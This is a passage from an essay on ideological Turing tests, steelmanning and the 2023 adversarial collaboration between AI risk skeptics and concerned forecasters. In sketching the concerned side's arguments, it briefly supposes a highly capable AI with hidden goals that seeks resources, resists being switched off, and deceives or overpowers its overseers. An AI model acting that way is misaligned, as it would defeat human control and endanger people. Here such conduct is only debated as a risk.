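| Vegans posing as non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans posing as vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
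| Vaccine supporters posing as opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents posing as supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers posing as Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers posing as Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

When the researchers compared impostors' arguments with genuine ones, vegans and non-vegans both passed 71% of the time. By the absolute criterion, non-vegans seem to understand vegans far better than vegans understand them, but this is because vegans agree with nearly any argument for veganism, while non-vegans are lukewarm about arguments on either side. Non-vegans even rated arguments for veganism slightly higher (4.55) than their own side's arguments against it (4.49). A vegan who reproduced a non-vegan's reasons perfectly would therefore usually get a lukewarm response, which fails the absolute criterion.

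The exact tie was partly luck, however. The non-vegans' baseline of 4.49 rounds down to 4, "neither agree nor disagree". If it had been 4.50, it would have rounded up to 5, and fewer of the vegans' arguments would have passed. The averages are a better guide because they involve no rounding. Vegans posing as non-vegans scored within 0.03 points of real non-vegans, and non-vegans posing as vegans scored within 0.19 points of real vegans, so there is still no sign that vegans understood their opponents less well.

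One pair of figures in the table looks wrong. The baseline for vaccine opponents, 5.57, rounds to 6, which is also the cutoff for the absolute criterion. The two pass rates for vaccine supporters should therefore be identical, but Brand and colleagues report 49% and 54%. The difference is too small to affect their conclusions.

It is harder to judge whether 54% or 71% is a good score. Some genuine arguments also fall below their own side's average, and the article's tables don't show what share would have passed. The researchers leave open whether people imitated opponents surprisingly well or did surprisingly badly at pleasing their own side. The impostors' arguments scored lower than the genuine ones in all six rows, so believers did notice some difference, but it was small except on vaccines.

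The rates also count individual arguments, not people, so we can't tell from them how many participants could give a full account of the other side. The researchers also helped the impostors by putting every argument into the first person and cutting the insults. One participant, asked what a vaccine opponent might say, wrote about "idiots" who think they will become magnetic. Raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This editing is fair if the aim is to measure whether people know the reasons, but no judge would have mistaken the original for a believer's argument.

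### Who does well

The experiments give little evidence that moderates, or people who study the other side, are better at imitating it. In the study by Mastroianni's team, strong partisans wrote fakes as convincing as those of weak partisans, and were just as good at judging. Age, race, gender, education and the politics of the people around each participant each changed performance by no more than five percentage points.

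Brand's participants reported how often they read about their topic and how often they discussed it with people who disagreed. The researchers had predicted that both habits would help, but neither did. On vaccines, people who argued with opponents more often were, if anything, slightly less likely to pass. On veganism, people who researched or discussed the subject more did worse by the absolute criterion, but that may only be because vegans talk about veganism more and faced the harder standard. Yeomans similarly found that politically sophisticated people described their own side's arguments on health care better than other people did, but not their opponents' arguments.

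These results don't prove that exposure is useless, because people who report "discussing" a topic could mean anything from patient conversation to hostile arguments online. But they do suggest that long involvement in a dispute isn't proof that someone understands the other side. A researcher who has argued about AI risk for ten years may have spent most of that time improving her own case.

Brand and colleagues also found no sign that belonging to a minority helped. They had thought that vegans and people who refuse vaccines might have the advantage that Caplan's commenter suspected.

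People can't tell how well they have done, either. Mastroianni's team asked writers what share of readers would believe them. The average guess was about right, but individual writers' guesses had almost no relation to their results. So a person's claim that he could easily pass for an opponent is very little evidence that he could.

### Whether passing goes with respect for opponents

Before writing anything, Brand's participants on Brexit and veganism said whether they thought their opponents were ignorant, irrational or immoral, and whether they had good reasons for their views. People who passed the test tended to think better of the other side. On Brexit the difference was tiny. Of those who passed, 41% rejected the idea that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38% of those who failed.

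On veganism, 70% of those who passed by the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. By the relative criterion, the gap was only 2 points, 58% compared with 56%.

The link probably collapsed because the absolute criterion mostly sorted people by diet. Non-vegans passed it more than twice as often as vegans, so comparing people who passed with people who failed largely meant comparing non-vegans with vegans. These two groups would have answered the question about morality differently anyway, because many vegans think that eating animals is wrong, while few non-vegans have a moral objection to eating vegetables. The relative criterion gives both groups the same pass rate, and almost all of the link disappears.

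The remaining difference is two or three percentage points. Brand and colleagues acknowledge that the association could run in either direction. Knowing an opponent's reasons may make the opponent seem less wicked, or people who already think well of their opponents may try harder to represent them. The direction hardly matters when the difference is this small, since many people who passed still thought badly of the other side and many who failed did not.

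### Whether the exercise changes attitudes

Gamba and colleagues measured the same people before and after they posed as an opponent, to see whether it made them less hostile, whereas Brand's study compares people at a single moment. The 203 participants were mostly students at the University of Michigan who held a view on an issue such as abortion, affirmative action or aid during the war in Ukraine, and were willing to discuss it.

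The researchers randomly assigned each student to defend either their own position or the opposite one. In the debate sessions, students prepared for 25 minutes and then argued by anonymous text chat for another 25. The two students in each pair actually agreed, but one was pretending not to. In the writing sessions, students only wrote a statement. Other participants then judged who was pretending and who had argued better, and a student had to succeed on both counts to win the main bonus.

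Students rated how warmly they felt toward people on each side of the issue, from 0 to 100. Immediately after writing for the opposite side, students felt 0.45 standard deviations (about nine points) warmer toward the side they liked less. Those who had debated for the opposite side warmed by 0.26 standard deviations (about five points). In a survey some weeks later, the effect of writing had disappeared, but the debaters were still 0.37 standard deviations warmer than at the start.

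Gamba and colleagues conclude that writing increases sympathy only briefly and that debate has a lasting effect. The evidence is thin. Only 13 of the people who had written for the opposite side answered the follow-up survey, so its result is very imprecise. The debates took place in 2023 and the writing sessions a year later, and the researchers did not randomly assign students to one or the other. The paper also reports the delay before the follow-up inconsistently, as two to four, two to six and four to six weeks.

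A more serious problem with crediting the role reversal is that students who debated for their own side also warmed a little. The difference between them and the students who switched sides was too small to distinguish from chance, both immediately and at follow-up. Twenty-five minutes of civil conversation with a stranger might account for most of the warming, whichever side a person defends.

The effect on opinions was stronger. Right after the exercise, 68% of those who had written for the opposite side and around 45% of those who had debated for it had moved toward that side or toward the middle. At follow-up the shares were 46% and 48%, compared with about 14% of those who had written for their own side. The advantage of switching sides was still detectable weeks later among the writers, but no longer among the debaters. The participants were students who had volunteered to discuss the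 issue, and most described themselves as liberal, so people with a career or a reputation invested in their position may well move less.

Students whom the judges picked as authentic, or as the better arguer, did not change detectably more than the others. This fits with the weak link that Brand's team found between passing and respect. An organizer who hopes to reduce hostility therefore has little reason to care who passes, and a drop in hostility isn't evidence that people understand each other. The margins of error are wide, though, and the analysis combines students who had posed as opponents with students who had argued sincerely.

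### Why the results differ

The findings of Yeomans and Mastroianni's team are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both studies, people struggled to tell genuine text from fake. Yeomans called the imitation poor, while Mastroianni's team called it a success because an ideological Turing test depends on what the judges notice. But an algorithm detected differences in the party statements too, so an impostor can pass the test and still write something measurably different from what believers write.

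The results also depend on what the judges are asked. Dawes's students and Brand's raters said whether they agreed with a statement, which favors mild statements. The bland imitations that Yeomans collected might have done quite well with Brand's raters, but worse with a judge who was asked whether the writer sounded like a real opponent of the law.

How well people pose as their opponents also depends on the subject. Brand's study is the best evidence because it used one method on three subjects. The gap between genuine and impostor arguments was at most 0.19 points on veganism and about 0.25 on Brexit, but between 0.57 and 0.75 on vaccines. Mastroianni suspects that his participants did well because everyone in America constantly hears about Democrats and Republicans. The details of a health insurance law are less familiar, which may partly explain why Yeomans's participants did badly.

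Mastroianni also cites surveys in which each party badly misjudges the other. For example, Republicans overestimate how many Democrats want open borders, and Democrats underestimate how many Republicans think sexism exists. These surveys don't contradict his result, because a person can know what a typical Democrat would say about immigration and still be wrong about how many Democrats want open borders. Some respondents may also give wrong answers to express dislike, and researchers tend to choose questions they expect people to get wrong.

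Length is a weaker explanation. Mastroianni's participants wrote whole statements and passed, which counts against his team's suggestion that Brand's participants did better than Yeomans's because listing reasons is easier than writing a statement. A thousand-word text would expose more gaps in an impostor's knowledge, but many sincere believers would also find it hard to write. Neither Mastroianni's team nor Brand's varied the length while keeping the subject the same, so its effect is unknown.

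The biggest uncertainty is how easy these tasks were. Neither team included a group of impostors known to be ignorant of the other side, such as people from another country who had never followed the dispute. Without one, we don't know how badly an ignorant person would have done, and he might have passed.

A short written test on AI risk could have the same weakness. A skeptic who has read one newspaper article could write a hundred words about how machines may become smarter than people and escape our control, and many worried readers would accept them as genuine. He would have much more trouble explaining why testing an AI before release might not reveal that it is dangerous. Similarly, a worried researcher can write that people have always panicked about new technology without being able to explain why many skeptics expect AI to spread through the economy slowly.

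## How steelmanning works, and why some prefer accurate restatement

A skeptic who can imitate a worried researcher for a hundred words may never have faced the best argument for worrying. One remedy is to restate an opponent's argument until the opponent accepts the restatement. Another, called steelmanning, is to improve the argument before answering it. The two differ, though people often treat them as the same, because the opponent may not hold the improved argument.

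### Restating a view until its holder agrees

John Stuart Mill gave the classic case for knowing the other side in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that," he wrote. Mill thought that someone who doesn't know the opposing reasons has no ground for preferring his own opinion and should suspend judgment. He has to hear those reasons from people who believe them and "defend them in earnest", because his own teachers will put them in their own words and attach refutations. Mill reckoned that 99 in 100 educated people had never done this, including many who could argue fluently for their own views.

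When a truth no longer has any opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilled devil's advocate could invent. This resembles steelmanning, but he recommended it for cases where there are no real believers to listen to, and the AI risk debate has plenty of believers on both sides.

The psychologist Carl Rogers proposed a rule that nobody in an argument may make a point until they have restated the previous speaker's ideas and feelings accurately and "to that speaker's satisfaction". He warned that this is extremely difficult, and that people who manage it have to revise drastically what they were about to say and risk changing their minds. Rogers presented his ideas in a 1951 talk at Northwestern University, which The Marginalian's *How to Fix Breakdowns in Communication* (2025) describes. Harvard Business Review published a version the next year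 and later reprinted it as *Barriers and Gateways to Communication* (Rogers and Roethlisberger, 1991).

His co-author, F. J. Roethlisberger, described a failure that resembles many bias accusations. A boss named Smith tells an employee named Bill the best way to do his job, and Bill says, "Oh yeah?" Smith explains again, clearly and logically, but Bill is still unconvinced. Smith assumes that either he hasn't been clear enough or Bill is too stupid to understand, and as he grows frustrated, he finds it easier to blame Bill. Another boss, Jones, hears the same "Oh yeah?" and asks Bill to say more about the job. People who argue about AI risk often behave like Smith and call a listener biased before finding out what the objection is.

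Under Rogers's rule, unlike in an ideological Turing test, the person whose view is being restated judges the summary and knows who is giving it. This makes errors easy to correct on the spot. But that person may approve a poor summary out of politeness, or keep rejecting good ones to put off the criticism, motives that blind judges don't have.

Rogers also expected too much from understanding. He thought that if labor and management could each state the other's case in a way the other side accepted, they would "almost surely" reach a reasonable solution. In a commentary published with the 1991 reprint, John Gabarro of Harvard Business School replied that understanding can improve a negotiation but can't resolve a conflict by itself.

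Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist who studied conflict, brought the rule into formal debate. The encyclopedia article *Rogerian argument* quotes him crediting Rogers with the idea that each debater should have to state the other's case before his own. Rapoport's book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) also has chapters on the "region of validity", the conditions under which an opponent is right, and on assuming that an opponent is similar to oneself. Rapoport himself apparently found these principles hard to follow. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a critic who agreed with them complained of a "wide discrepancy" between the principles and Rapoport's comments on the critic's own work.

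Most people know these ideas from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose four rules appear, slightly reworded, on the blog Psybertron. A critic should first re-express the target's position so well that the target says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." The critic should next list points of agreement and anything learned from the target, and only then criticize. In a footnote that *Rapoport's Rules* reproduces, Dennett explained that he based the rules on his memory of letters from Rapoport, which now seem to be lost. According to Farnam Street, Dennett offered the rules as a remedy for caricature, because people who hunt for contradictions in an opponent's position tend to find easy targets that have little to do with the real issue.

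Dennett asks for more than Rogers, who only requires the speaker to agree that the summary is accurate. Dennett wants the speaker to prefer the summary to his original wording. Psybertron calls the result a steelman, but a summary can improve the wording of a position without improving the argument. The speaker has to recognize the position as his own, and he won't thank a critic who has added a premise he rejects.

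Following the rule takes time. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Rapoport’s First Rule and Efficient Reading*, observed that critics almost never follow it and that doing so may not always be worth the time, although it helps readers like him who want a quick impression of a debate. Sunstein (2026), in *The Ethics of Argument (with special reference to the Rapoport Rules)*, favors a presumption that academics and lawyers should follow Dennett's rules, partly because readers may trust a generous critic more. He doubts that the rules make sense when the target has made a plain error of fact or logic, or is arguing in bad faith. That exception is reasonable, but people on both sides of the AI debate think the other side's errors are plain, so either side could use it to skip the restatement.

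### How to build a steelman

A steelman begins with the same restatement and then departs from it on purpose:

1. Identify the conclusion and the premises that support it, including any the speaker left unstated.
2. Find the weakest premise.
3. Replace it with the strongest available premise that still supports the conclusion, or one close to it.
4. Answer the repaired argument. If you can't, your own view needs to change.

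A more modest premise is easier to defend but usually supports a weaker conclusion, so a steelmanner often ends up arguing that a claim is probably true when the speaker said it was certainly true.

Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) compares steelmanning to making a straw man, because both alter the original argument, one to strengthen it and the other to weaken it. The article also distinguishes steelmanning, which may change an argument even when its meaning is clear, from the principle of charity, which applies only when a statement is ambiguous. For example, if someone says "AI isn't dangerous" and could mean either today's chatbots or any possible AI, a charitable listener assumes they mean chatbots, since that claim is easier to defend. The speaker can then confirm or correct this guess.

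### "AI is only a text predictor"

Suppose a skeptic says, "AI is only a text predictor, so it can't threaten humanity."

Someone restating the skeptic's view faithfully might say, "You think a language model just continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. It can write that it wants power, but it doesn't want anything or understand what it writes, so there is no reason to fear that it will turn on us." The skeptic would probably agree that this is their view.

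His weakest premise, which he left unstated, is that a text predictor can't do anything dangerous. Predicting a text well can take skill in its subject. For example, being able to play chess helps in predicting the next move in the record of a game. The claim that models "only" predict text is also out of date, because companies now train them by rewarding them for completing tasks, and give them tools to run programs and use the web.

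A steelmanner could replace that premise with a claim about how AI gets its skills: "AI learns from human writing and from tasks where a computer can quickly check the result, such as coding. Overpowering humanity would take skills that are much harder to teach this way, such as running a secret project for years while people try to stop it. AI will be superb at many jobs long before it is a threat, and we will have time to notice the danger."

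To answer this, a member of the concerned group would have to argue that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, or that developers will learn to train AI on long projects because customers will pay for that. Steelmanning has revealed a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view on the main dispute. The crux here is how far skills learned on checkable tasks carry over.

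The skeptic denied that AI understands anything, so the steelman stops being his own view when it includes the claim that AI learns real skills. It also changes his "can't" to "not for a long time". Proof that the skills carry over might not change his mind. To answer him, you would need to argue that a machine can do harm without wanting or understanding anything, just as a chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it understands chess.

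### "A smarter species always wipes out the weaker"

Now suppose someone in the concerned group says, "A smarter species always wipes out the weaker one, and AI will be smarter than us."

A faithful restatement would be: "You think that whenever a more intelligent species has competed with a less intelligent one, the less intelligent one has died out, as other kinds of humans did after ours spread. You think AI will be to us what we were to them." The restatement has to keep "whenever", because a listener who softens it to "often", even out of kindness, has begun to repair the argument.

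The word "always" is also the weakest part. Rats and crows do well in human cities, and people protect some of the chimpanzees they could easily exterminate. Besides, AI did not evolve to compete for territory, and people decide what to train it for.

A steelmanner could drop the claim about species and write: "If a machine is far more capable than we are and we can't switch it off, it will get its way when its goals conflict with ours. Nobody knows how to be sure what goals an AI has, because training rewards behavior that looks good to the trainers. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and no human interference. So there is a substantial chance that we would lose control of such a machine and not survive." Skeptics might answer that AI will gain power gradually, and that developers will find bad goals by testing weaker systems first. The crux would then be whether tests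 on weaker systems show how stronger ones will behave.

The steelman changes the speaker's view by dropping his law about species and claiming a substantial chance instead of a certainty. Many people who worry about AI would gladly accept both changes. But this speaker may have been making an evolutionary argument, that when many AIs compete, the ones that grab the most resources will spread, whatever their designers intended. In that case "species" was central to his argument, and the steelmanner discarded it as a bad analogy. Testing each AI for bad goals doesn't fully answer him, since a few aggressive AIs might still outcompete many harmless ones.

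### Whether steelmanning should be the normal practice

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the AI safety institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks people steelman too much. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), he calls it "a useful niche skill". He would rather people focus on learning about the subject, looking for cruxes, and trying to pass each other's ideological Turing tests. Passing, for him, means describing someone's beliefs and reasons correctly. He doesn't care whether people can also imitate the jargon, as an impostor in Caplan's chat room would need to.

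Bensinger argues that what a person believes is a question of fact. If you replace someone's mistaken belief with a better one, you make it harder to notice the mistake and to understand what the person does because of it. He doesn't object to brainstorming better arguments, as long as you admit you are changing the subject.

He also quotes people who dislike being steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants to AI safety research, wrote in 2017 that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning is for ideas you have met only in a poor form. Someone who has read a bad newspaper article about advanced AI shouldn't dismiss the whole subject, and can try to imagine what a smarter advocate would say. When talking to an advocate they respect, they should try to pass that person's Ideological Turing test instead. Yudkowsky made an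 exception for offering a steelman openly to show your own assumptions, if you are ready to hear that the exact argument matters.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both hold unusual views, which may be why steelmen bother them. People repair an argument with premises they already find plausible, so they replace more of an unusual argument than of a familiar one. Someone who turns "superintelligent AI would kill everyone" into "AI will destroy jobs and spread false news" has produced a claim that more people would accept but that no longer makes Yudkowsky's point.

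Zack M. Davis argued the opposite of Bensinger's view in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024). He argues that we usually want to know about the world, and that other people's beliefs matter mainly for what they can tell us about it. He admits that he couldn't pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and considers this "basically fine" because he has strong reasons to doubt both and limited time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they criticize him, since that would make it harder for them to point out his mistakes. But if he can fix a flaw in a criticism, he wants to, because the repaired version may expose a real weakness in his ideas. He compares this to programming, where people routinely accept a colleague's suggestion with changes of their own.

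Davis is right about critics, since a skeptic who only vaguely understands the case for AI risk can still correctly identify a faulty step in one argument. The comparison with extrasensory perception is less convincing, because Davis starts with strong reasons to think it doesn't exist. Both camps in the AI debate believe they have reasons that strong, but whether they do is part of the dispute.

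The comparison with programming is also imperfect, because a programmer can run the altered program and the colleague can see which lines changed, while someone who repairs an argument in his head has no such check. Davis accepts that people sometimes make an argument worse when they think they are steelmanning it, and says they should then try to pass the ideological Turing test. But they won't know they need the test unless they show the repaired argument to someone who holds the view.

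A commenter on Davis's essay asked how anyone can improve an argument without understanding it, and whether people must therefore pass the ideological Turing test first. Davis answered that understanding comes in degrees. He said he can often follow a comment well enough to get something from it, even though he couldn't have written it himself. He added that someone who would do very badly on the test should just say "I don't get it".

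That is a fair answer for a single faulty step, but it works less well for a whole position. Another commenter pointed out that people leave out some reasons because they seem obvious and others because they take too long to explain. A reader can therefore fully understand and improve the reasons someone wrote down without learning that there were others.

*In favor of steelmanning*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, offers a more self-interested defense. It defines a steelman as the version of an argument that seems strongest to the person doing the steelmanning, and says its purpose is to take useful ideas from other people. For example, a friend who sees that you are sad might suggest getting a dog, even though you don't much like dogs. The friend talks about how joyful dogs are, which doesn't persuade you, but also mentions that having one makes the house feel less empty. You might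 dwell on the joy if you were trying to pass as your friend, but if you take up the point about the empty house, you may realize that you should get a cat.

The cat may be an excellent idea, but it doesn't answer the friend's case for a dog. The author acknowledges this, describing a steelman as "fanfiction of your idea", and recommends aiming for accurate restatement during a conversation and steelmanning afterwards, in private. The author also admits to often stopping at the steelman because passing an ideological Turing test is harder. One reader asked why anyone would invent a stronger version of an argument when they could look one up. Looking one up is good advice for the AI risk debate, since both camps have published their arguments at length.

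Another reader of Davis's essay suggested that steelmanning is best for positions rather than people, and this settles much of the dispute. If the question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the best argument matters, whoever thought of it. But a bias accusation is about a person, and to judge it you need to know his actual reasons. If you refute a better argument that he never made and he doesn't change his mind, that isn't evidence of bias.

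### How a steelman can hide a misunderstanding

Accurate restatement tests whether someone knows the case opponents actually make, while steelmanning tests whether they can answer the best case available. A skeptic could restate the remark about smarter species perfectly, refute it by pointing to rats and crows, and never encounter the argument about an AI's goals. Steelmanning would reveal that omission, but it can also leave a misunderstanding of what opponents believe uncorrected.

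Suppose a skeptic tells a worried researcher that AI will change the economy slowly, so people will have time to adapt. She assumes he means that AI will soon stop improving and thinks he has argued this badly, so she builds a better case for him, based on the cost of chips and a shortage of good training data. Then she answers it with evidence that AI has kept improving despite both. But the skeptic never expected AI to stop improving. He thinks hospitals, courts and factories take years to change how they work, however good the technology is, so he accepts all her evidence without changing his mind.

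This looks like bias to her, because she supported his view better than he did and then refuted it, and he still won't change his mind. She is now in the position Smith was in with Bill, but more confident, because she believes she has refuted the strongest version of the argument. If she had first asked, "Do you mean that AI will stop improving?", he would have said no and told her about the hospitals. She could then have strengthened the argument he does hold, perhaps by adding that factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and she would have had a harder objection to answer.

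## How well AI risk forecasters summarized each other's arguments

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to question each other for eight weeks. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together under agreed rules to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted to explain why the two camps' forecasts still differed after the 2022 forecasting tournament. Their first hypothesis, which Scott Alexander and other readers of the results had already raised, was that the camps did not understand each other's arguments. If so, enough good conversation should bring the forecasts closer together. The other hypotheses were that the camps had different expectations for the years before 2030, different expectations for the longer run, or different outlooks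 on matters well beyond AI.

### Who took part and what they did

In the tournament, the eleven skeptics had all put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. The researchers chose people who had explained their forecasts well and been pleasant to work with.

The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The project's organizers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover, above 10%. To find people who could present the case for concern clearly, the organizers started with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work and funded the project.

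Before the discussions, the researchers asked the skeptics to read Holden Karnofsky's essay series *Most Important Century* and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most skeptics also attended three hour-long sessions with AI risk experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The researchers don't describe a matching list of skeptical reading for the concerned group.

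Participants argued mostly on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when people became combative. The calls resembled Carl Rogers's exercise, although the published description includes no rule that a speaker had to approve the summary before the conversation moved on. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

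### What each side wrote for the other

A survey at the end asked everyone for the three best arguments each side had made. The researchers sorted the answers under headings into four lists, two showing each group's own case and two showing each group's version of the other's case. They judged the lists similar enough to show that both groups had "a good model" of what the other thought.

The first table compares the skeptics' own headings with the concerned group's summary of them. Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend.

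| The skeptics' own arguments | In the concerned group's summary? |
|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong in a short time | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theoretical arguments deserve little weight without real-life examples | Yes |
| People will probably solve the problems of alignment and control | Roughly: people may stop dangerous AI, as they have controlled other dangerous technologies |
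| There is too little evidence that AIs will want to harm large numbers of people | No |
| 2100 is too soon | No |

The second table does the same for the concerned group's case. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek resources and resist being switched off.

| The concerned group's own arguments | In the skeptics' summary? |
|---|---|
| Survival would require many things to go right | No |
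| Past frequencies are a poor guide to a technology like this | Yes |
| Progress is fast | Yes |
| Instrumental convergence is likely | Yes, as something that "may be likely" |
| Alignment is hard and nobody knows how to achieve it | Yes |
| Short-term incentives make developers careless | Yes |

The skeptics also attributed to the other side two arguments that are not among that side's own headings. One was that powerful technology is inherently risky when people understand it poorly. The other was that people should be very cautious about extremely dangerous scenarios even if they are unlikely.

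The concerned group covered about four of the skeptics' six headings, and the skeptics covered about five of the concerned group's six. These counts come from matching Rosenberg and colleagues' headings by eye; the researchers made no such count themselves. Each heading pools the answers of several people.

Pooling answers can make a group look better informed than its members are, because an argument gets a heading even if hardly anyone mentions it. Under instrumental convergence, an idea central to the case for worrying about AI, the researchers quote only two skeptics, under the aliases Blake and Eve. Nobody scored individuals, so the survey can't show how many of the other nine skeptics could have explained the idea.

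The list of headings can also hide things that people did say. The concerned group's list has no heading for "2100 is too soon", but the researchers quote survey answers about it elsewhere. Quentin, a concerned participant, thought the skeptics' most interesting point was how long it may take to integrate AI into the economy, and Zoe made a similar remark. Wesley and Vincent wrote that history is evidence against very fast economic growth, which the researchers filed under the objection to theoretical arguments. Someone else might have filed all four answers under "2100 is too soon" and counted five headings out of six.

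The concerned group also touched on the skeptics' doubt about AI's motives. Yael suggested that an AI might see "no point" in killing everybody, and Zoe thought it would probably have to want to do that. Both remarks appear under the difficulty of killing everyone, so four out of six understates what the concerned group knew.

The concerned group's omissions are more serious than the skeptics'. The one heading that the skeptics missed comes from a single survey answer, Yael's remark that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that it depends on several things all happening. Of the two headings that the concerned group missed, one comes from the answers of five skeptics and the other from the answers of four. If the omissions do reflect ignorance, the concerned group missed more of what its opponents cared about.

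But leaving out an argument is weak evidence that someone didn't know it. Each person could name only three arguments, and the survey asked for the best ones, so people may have left out an argument because they thought it was poor. If all eleven concerned participants knew an argument and each had a one in ten chance of choosing it, the chance that none of them would choose it is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%.

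The headings are also shallow. In their summaries, the skeptics Kim and Ike called alignment "unsolved/unsolvable" and mentioned the difficulty of getting aligned behavior, respectively, but neither explained why it would be difficult. Stella, who was in the concerned group, had argued in discussion that a system trained on human data might imitate human behavior without sharing the thinking behind it, and then act in unintended ways in a new situation. A skeptic who can explain this argument understands much more than one who knows only that alignment is supposed to be hard.

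The concerned group's summaries have similar gaps. Dean argued that deception costs an AI resources, so a deceptive system would probably perform worse than an honest one. Ash pointed out that predators choose their fights carefully because violence is risky for the attacker too. Neither point appears in the quoted summaries of the skeptics' case. The researchers acknowledge that understanding an argument may go deeper than being able to summarize it, and that this deeper understanding may take longer to reach.

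### Blake's accusations

Blake, one of the skeptics, included an accusation of bias in the case for each side. When giving the best skeptical arguments, Blake wrote that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity" and imagines disasters based on theories that will have little to do with reality. Blake compared this to the fear of Y2K, the computer bug that many people expected to cause chaos on January 1, 2000.

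When giving the other side's best arguments, Blake wrote as an angry member of that side might. Writing in that voice, Blake said the skeptics, "their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding", had offered no convincing reason not to worry about instrumental convergence. In another answer, Blake portrayed the skeptics as too attached to "irrelevancies like base rates" (the frequencies of similar events in the past).

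These answers are accurate in substance. Two concerned participants, Ume and Pascal, listed the same argument about instrumental convergence themselves, without the insult. The remark about theories is the skeptics' usual objection with a mention of silos added. So someone can accurately state an opposing argument and still believe that the people who make it are biased.

It is less certain that the tone is accurate. None of the survey answers quoted from the concerned group calls the skeptics smug. Blake may have picked up this accusation from conversations, or imagined how worried people talk about skeptics in private. Believers who read the answer without knowing its author might have recognized their own frustration or spotted a fake.

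Blake also made the accusation directly, writing in discussion that concerned people have a "bias towards catastrophe" because they find it far easier to picture futures that end in catastrophe than harmless ones. Wesley, a concerned participant, told Blake on a call that he could see many ways the future might go, but that "very few of them leave humans alive". Wesley held this view as a conclusion, though to Blake it looked like a failure of imagination. The skeptics' pooled summary left out this same argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

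### How this differed from an ideological Turing test

The researchers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether they felt understood. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. In their comments, some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

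People's satisfaction with a discussion is a poor measure of how accurately their opponents understood them, because an opponent's manners can affect how much they enjoy the discussion, whether or not the opponent grasps their point.

The researchers compared the lists themselves, knowing which group had produced each one, so nobody judged the summaries blind. But they showed participants the results and took suggestions on how to interpret the disagreement, which may have caught some errors.

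The researchers also had no baseline for how much two lists from the same group would differ. If they had split the skeptics in half and asked each half for the skeptical case, the two lists might have matched on all six headings or on only four. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether four out of six is a good score.

The choice of participants probably helped as well, since the project brought together people known for clear explanation and cooperation. It also paid them by the hour and gave them moderators. The project shows what two groups can learn about each other under much better conditions than an argument on social media.

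The skeptics' better score may reflect their reading list, their sessions with experts and their longer hours. Nobody tested the participants at the start, so we can't tell how much they already knew. Alexander could have been right that many superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments in 2022. If so, the skeptics in this project learned the arguments during those eight weeks and still rejected them.

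Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the first hypothesis "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" fits better. The survey makes it unlikely that these 22 people disagreed mainly because they had never understood the outlines of each other's arguments, but it doesn't show whether they understood the details, or whether other people in the debate know even the outlines.

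A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), reports that many AI experts who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were also the least worried. Alexander's explanation would predict this pattern. However, people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come before the knowledge. Familiarity with safety concepts also doesn't show whether worried experts know the skeptics' arguments.

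### What happened to the forecasts

These are the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The skeptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell slightly, so the group moved in no clear direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one revised upward to correct a typing error.

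Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts and nobody in the group raised one. But three of the six said they did so because of how politicians and the public had responded. OpenAI had released GPT-4 shortly before the project began, and governments were starting to pay attention to AI risk. One of the three lowered an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because slowing AI development now seemed more feasible.

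Of the remaining three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, another had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover, and the third gave no reason. So at most three of the eleven seem to have changed their forecasts because of what they read or heard in the project.

Participants in other adversarial collaborations report more change. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said they had updated their beliefs somewhat, 24% said they had not, and about 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these scholars had run studies with their opponents and learned when each side's intuition held. The AI forecasters could only exchange arguments about events that might be decades away, so they had less reason to change their forecasts.

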